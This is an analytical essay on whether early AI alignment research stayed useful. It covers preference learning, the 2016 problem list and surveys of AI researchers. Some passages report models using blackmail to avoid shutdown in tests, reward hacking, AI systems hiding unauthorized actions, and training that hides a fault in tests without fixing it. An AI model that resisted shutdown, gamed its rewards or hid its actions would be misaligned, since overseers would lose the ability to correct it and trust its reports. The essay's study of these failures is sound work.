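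A new architecture would affect some safety methods much more than others. Developers now read the reasoning that models write out in ordinary words, which Ord calls an extraordinary and unexpected advantage. They would lose this with a design that reasoned entirely in numbers. Developers also test a model before release, assuming it will not change afterwards. Drexler's separation of learning from use allows a model to stay the same, but Sutton wants systems that keep learning while they work, and their test results could soon be out of date. A system that learned mostly from its own actions might also know less about what people approve of than one that began with their writing. Methods that treat the system as a black box, such as limiting what it can access or having a second system check its work, should need less change.

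Hanson's argument could therefore return in a new form. Someone might accept that language models are dangerous enough to study and still say that the machines that matter most will have a different design, so most of the work should wait for it. The small example from the discussion of timing shows what this depends on. Let p be the chance that the most dangerous systems will be language models. Suppose that 80 per cent of today's safety work would still apply if they are and 20 per cent if they are not. These figures are invented, like the others in that example. The chance that early work still applies is then

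q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

For the near machine, a unit of saved resources was worth 0.36. Early work is worth more than that if p is above about 27 per cent. Sutton might put p below 27 per cent, but most people at the leading AI companies would put it far above.

This version of the waiting argument is weaker than the one Hanson made in 2019. Language models already do a growing share of AI research, so they may well help design whatever replaces them, and people will need to know whether they can trust that work. Safety research on language models could therefore be worth doing even if p is low. Hanson has also conceded that working on a particular design makes sense in proportion to the chance that people will use it. In 2019 people had to guess at that chance because the machines did not exist, but now they can study the leading candidate.

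## Which early alignment work proved useful

The models of timing depend on how much early research keeps its value when the architecture changes, and so far that number has been a guess, like Ord's figure of less than a tenth. Some evidence is now available, because people were working on alignment for years before large language models existed. Three questions are worth asking about each piece of that early work:

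- Did developers use the idea in later systems?
- Did it predict something that people later observed?
- Would somebody have found it anyway, without any worry about future AI?

Nobody can rerun history, so answers to the last question are partly guesswork. The test is also easier than the one Hanson has in mind, because the game-playing agents of 2017 and the language models of 2022, though very different, were both neural networks. If early ideas had failed to survive even that change, Hanson would have a very strong case. Their survival is weaker evidence against him, since he is concerned with a machine of unknown design eighty years away.

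### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the readings of its sensors, and a simple formula would probably reward something other than a scrambled egg. They connected this difficulty to recent worries about misaligned AI, including Russell's, and had people compare examples of behaviour instead of writing formulas. Their method has four steps:

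1. An agent acts in a game or simulation, and the program takes clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to earn higher scores from the reward model, and the agent's new behaviour supplies new clips.

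The steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the agent as it changes. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If two options have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 per cent. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's answers as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so that an occasional slip would not distort the scores.

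The method needed little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and each of the simulated robotics and Atari experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents that could see the true reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In a driving game, the agent did better than one trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it passed any. In Q\*bert, where short clips were confusing, the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward.

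One failure was as informative as the successes. In one test, a program replaced the human judges. It compared clips by the game's true score and made all its comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The agent was exploiting a reward model that captured only part of the true reward.

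Researchers then applied the method to language models, training them in 2019 and 2020 to continue a text in a particular style and to summarise documents. Summarising suits the method well because a reader can usually tell which of two summaries is better, but nobody can write a formula for a good one.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied learning from human feedback to almost anything a customer might ask for. They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word on web pages. A model trained that way may answer a request by making things up or ignoring the instructions. Forty contractors first wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. The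 researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. OpenAI named the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable values) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and it still accepted false premises in questions. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked its answers about as much as those who had.

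Most of the details had changed in five years.

| | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Clips of one or two seconds | Written answers |
| Starting point | Untrained network | GPT-3 |
| Human data | 700 comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | Written answers for about 13,000 requests, rankings for 33,000 |
| Reward model | Usually the average of three networks | One score |

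The method still worked because it needs only outputs that a person can compare and a system that can be trained to score higher. It doesn't depend on the rules of Pong or on how the agent chooses its moves. The new architecture probably also made it work better. An Atari agent had to learn to play from scratch, but GPT-3 could already write essays and code, so feedback mostly had to bring out abilities it already had. That would explain why InstructGPT often followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, even though its training included very few of either.

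The formula also remained in use. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several later ways to train language models on preferences. One of them, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula for comparisons but adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Another needs no comparisons, only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable.

The 2017 design handled uncertainty in a way much closer to Russell's proposal than later systems did. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the clips on which the three disagreed most, so that human feedback went to the cases where the program was least certain. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. They also noted that it was a special case of an assistance game, in which the person can act only by stating preferences. InstructGPT learned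 from human choices, as Russell's third principle requires, but its reward model produced a single score with no measure of uncertainty, and the language model was trained to maximise that score. Developers therefore adopted Russell's idea of learning preferences from human choices, but mostly left out the uncertainty that he considers most important.

### The problem list of 2016

A year before the Atari experiments, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had tried to make the subject less speculative. They thought that talk of superintelligence often lacked precision, so they listed five problems that researchers could already study in ordinary machine learning. They illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

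- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although people can rarely check its work.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
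- **Distributional shift:** it uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning and systems that learn from labelled examples, but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. Their clearest prediction was that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, because complicated systems have more bugs and capable agents can exploit them in more ways. A measure that normally tracks success can also stop tracking it when a system optimizes hard for the measure, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, if a cleaning robot's reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

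Ten years later, the models in Epoch's research test did something very similar, repeating much the same run until they got a lucky score. A higher score usually means a better training method, but not when it is obtained this way. Anthropic's researchers also still treated reward hacking as an open problem in 2026. The prediction that it would persist in very different systems was therefore right. It is harder to say whether reward hacking has become more common, because that would take counts from comparable tasks over the years, and the robot's task in the office is not very comparable to a research project.

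The prediction was based partly on problems in existing systems. Game-playing agents were already exploiting glitches in 2016. In an older experiment, an evolutionary program meant to design a timing circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. This fits Hanson's expectation that problems appear first on a small scale. But Amodei and colleagues drew the right general lesson from these cases, and it applied to systems that nobody had yet built.

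Other researchers soon took up the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated worlds. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the visible reward but failed wherever it left out something the designers wanted. This was expected, since neither program had any mechanism for dealing with such omissions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the list a landmark and uses the same five headings.

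The remedies proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" have a weaker record than the problems it listed. To limit side effects, it suggested penalising a robot for changing its surroundings. But a robot that wanted nothing to change would also resist changes made by other people, and doing nothing is a poor baseline for judging its actions if it is carrying something heavy when it stops. Anthropic's 2026 account of its safety training mentions no such penalty. The paper's ideas on oversight were more successful. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict a reward that people could supply only occasionally, and proposed Atari games as a first test. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the paper, were among the researchers who did almost exactly that in 2017. Preference learning may therefore have been the paper's most useful product.

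### Shutdown and the theory of agents

Russell and others predicted that a machine pursuing a goal would try to stay switched on, since it could not achieve the goal otherwise. In recent tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies have sometimes used blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. The prediction was successful as a forecast of behaviour, and it came years before any system could act that way.

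The reason for the behaviour is less certain. In one example from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote that its removal would end its ability to serve its main goal, which is very close to Russell's argument. But Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly fallen back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI, because its safety training had not covered such situations. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and better after training on stories about well-behaved AIs. So a language model may resist shutdown partly because it has read about machines that do, which was not part of Russell's argument. The two explanations are compatible, since the scenario also gave the model a strong goal, but they suggest different remedies. Russell would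 make the machine less sure of its goal, whereas Kutasov and colleagues trained it on different stories about AI.

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, tried to build a mathematical theory of agents that would apply regardless of what the machine was made of. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and what probability it should assign to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove. In 2016 they published an answer to the second question, called logical induction. Its probabilities behave like prices in a market that no trader with limited computing time can exploit for unlimited profit. The result is elegant, but the algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems, and it played no part in InstructGPT or in the training that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

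In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky had already written in 2022 that humanity was almost certainly doomed because people had ignored his early warnings, and he saw basically no promising directions in the field. He thinks everyone else started too late, not that MIRI started too early, and he is as pessimistic about experiments on working systems as about theory. But people building language models have found very little they could use in the theory, as Hanson would have expected from work without a design.

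Some theoretical results hold for every design, so a change of architecture won't make them obsolete. One commenter on a 2022 blog post about AI safety pointed out that finding even a nearly optimal strategy is, in general, computationally intractable for a machine that learns in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The problem is tractable if the machine can recover from any mistake. This result implies that learning by trial and error in dangerous settings is hard, but it doesn't show how to train a safe model.

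### Whether it would have happened anyway

Hanson could accept nearly all of this history. Christiano and colleagues experimented on agents they could run, noticed the failure in Pong and learned from it. The 2016 list started from glitches people had already seen. MIRI's theory was the furthest from any working system, and developers have used it least. We would expect this pattern if people need something concrete to work on before they can find and fix its faults.

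Preference learning might also have been developed without anyone worrying about future AI. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed an existing basic approach, which other researchers had tried on much smaller problems in 2012 and 2014. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also presents their work as an extension of existing methods to larger networks. By 2019, other researchers had used human feedback as a reward for translation and dialogue. Companies had a commercial reason to continue this work, since customers would rather pay for a model that does what they ask, and a model a hundred times smaller is much cheaper to run.

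Still, the most obvious alternative at the time, training language models to follow instructions on large public collections of language tasks, worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections and compared the resulting models with a baseline that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73 per cent of the time, but preferred the other two models only 27 and 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI supplied both the requests and the judges, which gave InstructGPT an advantage, but the gap is large. Alignment researchers probably brought preference learning into use a few years early, and the field would probably have found it eventually without them.

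Developing it earlier was not clearly good for safety, because a method that makes AI more useful attracts customers and investment, which may bring dangerous systems sooner. More generally, the early work that developers used most is also the work they had most reason to do anyway, while MIRI's theory, which no company was likely to pay for, has had little practical use.

Defenders of early work can reply that it produced people and questions as well as methods. Christiano and Jan Leike worked on the Atari experiments and then on InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's alignment team. Leike also contributed to Anthropic's 2026 study, as did Chris Olah, who helped write the 2016 list, and Amanda Askell, who worked on InstructGPT. Dario Amodei became Anthropic's chief executive. If nobody had studied alignment before 2020, the companies would have had to find and train such people while they were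 already selling language models. Ord thought this kind of growth was worth starting early. The argument supports building a field more than it supports any particular theory the field produced.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, shows how that growth can happen. He had known about the AI risk community since about 2005 but kept his distance. In *OpenAI!*, a June 2022 blog post, he recalled his reaction to Yudkowsky's appeals: even if the danger was real, "what on earth do you want me to do about it today?" His objection, nearly the same as Hanson's, was that people knew so little about a future superintelligent AI that anything they did would probably be useless or make things worse.

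In the same post, Aaronson announced that he was taking a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The bigger one was that researchers could now test their intuitions against systems such as GPT-3. He thought such testing was almost the only way people had ever succeeded at anything outside mathematics. The other reason was that Christiano, his former student, and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. He compared it to the web in 1992, very primitive but with obvious room to build. He had told his readers that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer, and Leike read the exchange and wrote to him.

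Aaronson also defended having waited. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he thought it was best to join a fringe subject when a path into the mainstream became visible. He had done that with quantum computing in the 1990s, and he believed many physicists of the 1930s had done it with chain reactions. If he had answered Yudkowsky's call in 2005, he might have had to take many other doubtful worries seriously too. He admitted this reasoning could be self-serving.

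Aaronson's story supports Hanson's view of when most researchers should join. But if Christiano had also stayed away until the machines were impressive, there would have been no foundations to attract Aaronson and perhaps nobody at OpenAI to recruit him. Hanson allows for this, since he wants a few people working on the problem at all times. The history fits his idea of a dozen or a hundred early researchers better than it fits complete neglect or a redesign of the whole field.

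Aaronson seems to have changed his mind much less once he had started. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed him about the position he called "reform AI alignment", which differed from the traditional view of the problem. After two years at OpenAI, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he was unsure whether his view of the subject's importance had changed at all since his first large change of mind.

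### From chatbots to agents

Preference learning still worked when it moved from games to language models, but it worked less well when language models became agents. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models used preferences about ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues explain that this training had been enough for chatbots but did not stop agents with tools from using blackmail in the shutdown tests. Hanson had warned that people were ignorant of both architecture and use, and here a change in use alone was enough to expose a gap.

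Kutasov and colleagues then studied which training would carry over to new situations. They used three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in which the AI always behaved well, reduced this only to 15 per cent. Using scores from Anthropic's own preference model to choose the examples worked even worse, probably because its scores were also a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such situations. When the examples included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

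The best material consisted of conversations in which a user, not Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. These looked nothing like the tests, yet a small set of them reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, matching the result Kutasov and colleagues got from 28 times as much material resembling the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

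Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped. In one experiment it cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tools to ordinary chat exercises produced a small gain, even when the tools were useless for the task.

Training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem instead of solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues studied mainly small and medium-sized models from their own company. They do not know how well the methods will work on more capable models, and do not expect the methods to prevent reward hacking if other parts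 of training encourage it.

These findings would have been almost impossible before language models, because an agent that plays Pong cannot learn from a story about an honest machine or give advice about a dilemma. The general aim since 2017 had been to teach a system what people want instead of writing it down, but the best way to do this depended on what the new systems could read.

By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was more cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. The May results still show that some training can carry over to certain tests, but this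 later evidence is a good reason not to rely on them in everyday use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) had described most models at the time as "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

The interpretability team has also moved in the direction Hanson would recommend. Its main project used to be a long-term attempt to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey reports that it now focuses more on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, including finding out why models misbehave and checking their internal activity for problems that don't show up in what they write. These checks have become more urgent because the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar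 change at Google DeepMind, whose team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which experiments could measure progress. Both teams could change course quickly because they already had years of practice at looking inside networks.

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which strengthens the case for having waited. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce each of ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. A funder who had saved money in 2016 could now buy a great deal of such research. But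 the agents needed public tests that measured each fault, so people had to identify the faults and design the tests first. Early work of that kind has kept more of its value than most of the specific remedies.

No such test is possible for a fault that people cannot recognise. *Returning to ARC* argues that most attempts to monitor and control AI will stop working once people cannot tell that an action is malicious even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the different methods may all fail at about the same time, before AI is superhuman at most things. In that case, experiments on current models would give little warning, and theory that does not depend on those models would be worth more than its record so far suggests, if somebody can make it work.

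## What AI researchers say about working on alignment now

AI researchers would have to carry out any redesign of their field, so their views on Russell's argument matter. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has presented the argument to samples of researchers and asked whether it identifies an important problem, how hard the problem is, and how valuable it is to work on it today. Most respondents think the problem is important and unusually hard, but by 2023 they were almost evenly split on whether work on it was more or less valuable than other work in AI.

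### The 2023 survey

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest survey round with published results. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies (15 per cent) in October 2023. Each respondent answered a random subset of the questions.

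About 1,300 people read Russell's summary of the danger, taken from an essay he wrote in 2014. He gives his usual two reasons for worry, that a machine's goal may not match human values and that a capable machine will try to keep running and acquire resources. He adds that if a machine's actions affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. People may care a great deal about one of those other variables, as the family in his later example cares about its cat, so Russell concludes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

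Of those who answered, 13 per cent called this one of the most important problems in the field, 41 per cent called it very important and 32 per cent moderately important. Thirty-six per cent thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21 per cent thought it was much harder. The next table gives the answers on the value of working on it today. The 2023 figures come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post that reproduces the results, and the earlier ones come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

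| Value of working on the problem today | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Much less than other problems in AI | 10 | 8 |
| Less | 30 | 22 |
| The same | 33 | 39 |
| More | 19 | 22 |
| Much more | 8 | 9 |

Grace and colleagues conclude that participants did not generally think the alignment problem more valuable to work on than other problems, but participants did not generally think it less valuable either. In 2023, 31 per cent rated it more valuable and 30 per cent rated it less valuable. With answers scored from −2 to +2, the average was 0.02.

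An average rating is also more favourable than it sounds, because the "other problems in AI" were the ones most of the field was working on, such as making programs better at using language or recognising images. A researcher who thinks alignment is as valuable as those might want many more people to work on it. But the question could be about either the first few researchers on a problem or the next one to join, and Hanson would answer those two versions very differently.

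The 85 per cent who did not reply might have answered differently. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who took part with 589 who did not. People working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among those who took part as among those who did not, which matters because companies build the most capable systems. Researchers with at least a thousand citations were also less likely to reply. Worried researchers could have been keener to answer, but the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and only 10 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace reports that people who had thought little about those effects gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similar, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few enthusiasts did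 not produce the extinction figure, and some reason to trust the answers about Russell's problem too.

### How opinion has changed

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used the same summary of Russell's argument and the same three questions. The table compares the survey rounds. Its last row comes from a separate question about AI safety research in general.

| Share of respondents who thought that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
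|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | two thirds | 82% | 86% |
| It is at least as valuable to work on today as other problems | one third | 60% | 70% |
| Society should give safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The largest change is in the second row. In 2016 most researchers thought, as Hanson does, that other problems could come first, but by 2023 fewer than a third did.

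Between the last two rounds of the survey, in 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who put the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21 to 13 per cent, but the share who thought it less valuable to work on today also fell, from 40 to 30 per cent. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Over the same period, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Perhaps researchers thought no better of Russell's argument than before but saw less time left to act on it. That would fit Hanson's view that people should respond to signs that AI is close.

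The 2022 round was much smaller, with 738 replies from authors at two conferences, so small differences between the rounds mean little. The wider 2023 sample probably does not explain the larger differences, because authors from those two conferences gave much the same answers that year as everyone else.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that its results were "coming soon".

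### Why an important problem might not be urgent

A researcher can think a problem important and still see no good way to start on it. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on LessWrong, calls it crazy not to count Russell's problem among the most important in the field. But it also quotes a rule that would excuse leaving it out, under which a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable way to attack it, however serious its consequences. Most respondents seem to have judged the problem's importance by its consequences rather than by whether there was a way to attack it. The 57 per cent who thought it harder than other problems had a reason to give a lower rating to the value of working on it.

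This is close to two of Hanson's premises, that people will know more later and that they usually need a concrete design to work on. It is only a guess about what respondents were thinking, because nobody asked them to explain their answers. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in AI reliability and security research, takes a more informative approach by having specialists rate 105 research areas separately for importance and ease of progress, then multiplying the two ratings. Applying the same method to Russell's problem would show whether people hold back because they doubt the danger or because they do not know what to do about it.

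Some respondents probably doubt the danger. In 2023, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 what the worst misunderstandings were, 74 people described one, and the most common answer was that people think human-level AI is closer than it is. Only 5 mentioned the expectation of sudden or surprising events, which is the mistake Hanson most wants to correct. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, 77 per cent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who thinks a danger is real but exaggerated might well call Russell's problem important and give it no special priority.

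Respondents also accepted Russell's claim that AI could pursue goals in unexpected ways more readily than his claim that it could seek power. In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that 82 per cent thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Russell's example of this failure is a robot that cooks the cat. But of the eleven traits listed, taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Russell needs that trait to explain why people could not switch the machine off and try again. If researchers expect machines to misread their goals but not to resist correction, it makes sense for them to call the problem important but put off working on it until it appears.

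### Where researchers part from Hanson

Hanson's case for waiting also depends on slow, steady progress and a distant arrival date, but the respondents' answers give these assumptions less support. Asked about an argument that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, 53 per cent gave it at least a roughly even chance of being correct. The median respondent also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task. That question does not mention a single system that escapes correction, so it does not quite describe foom, but 10 per cent is still a higher chance of very rapid change than someone relying on Hanson's sixth premise would want.

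The surveys also used Hanson's method of forecasting from past progress in researchers' own specialities. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked participants how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. Half of the participants had worked in their area for five years or less, whereas Hanson had asked about the past twenty years. He could fairly object that newcomers had seen only a period of fast progress. But most participants also said that progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant pace probably overestimates the time remaining.

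These dates are unreliable because small changes in wording move them by decades. People who named a year for an even chance of human-level AI put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The date also moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation rather than every task, although the two events are nearly the same. A researcher who expects 2116 has a much better reason to postpone alignment work than one who expects 2047. The questions about Russell's problem had only one wording, which presented his argument without a reply, so nobody knows how much a different wording would have changed the answers.

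### Whether current methods will lead to general intelligence

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). This bears on Hanson's point that nobody knows the architecture of advanced AI. The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025 (AAAI 2025). According to The Decoder, the 475 respondents were mostly academics, and 53 per cent were from North America.

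Hanson could cite this result as support. If three quarters of researchers expect today's methods to fall short, much of today's safety work may be aimed at the wrong kind of system. Several of the field's best-known figures have also said that language models will fall short. But researchers were asked whether more of the same methods would be enough, and a respondent could answer "unlikely" while expecting the missing ideas to be additions to a language model. Much safety work would still apply after such additions. Systems could also become dangerous before they reach general intelligence.

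The 76 per cent figure is also a share of people, not a probability. In the earlier example with invented numbers, safety work on language models was worth doing now if those models had more than about a 27 per cent chance of being the most dangerous systems. Someone who calls an outcome "unlikely" may well give it a chance that high. The AAAI result therefore shows that most of these researchers expected the design to change, but it does not show that they thought work on the present design was wasted.

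### How much has changed in practice

The clearest result in the AI Impacts surveys is support for more safety research, which is the smallest of Russell's three requests. The question defined safety research broadly, as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, including making systems easier to interpret and studying policy. It asked whether this research should have more priority than it had, without giving a figure for how much it had. Respondents who thought a few hundred researchers were too few would have given the same answer, "more", as those who thought ten thousand were too few. The surveys did not ask respondents to estimate the share of AI research that goes to safety, and the answers cannot show what that share is or should be.

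The *Expert Survey* describes a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills. This fits Dai's argument that people would be harder to find than money. It also suggests that safety research could not grow quickly even if everyone who answered "more" got what they wanted.

The survey had no question about Russell's largest request, to rebuild AI without fixed objectives. Its summary of his argument describes only the danger, and the word "uncertain" does not appear in it. Developers' practice is better evidence on this point than researchers' survey answers. More people now work on the problem Russell described, but developers have mostly left out the uncertainty about objectives that he proposed as the remedy.

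All these answers are also old for a subject that changes so quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent of one set of those problems. The people who judged Russell's problem in 2023 had not seen models work alone for a day or resist shutdown in tests, and might now rate it differently.

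A newer survey would still only measure opinion. Knowing better than anyone what their systems can do does not make AI researchers good judges of when research on a future danger will be useful. Hanson relied on their judgement for his forecast, and Russell wrote an article arguing that many of them were wrong.
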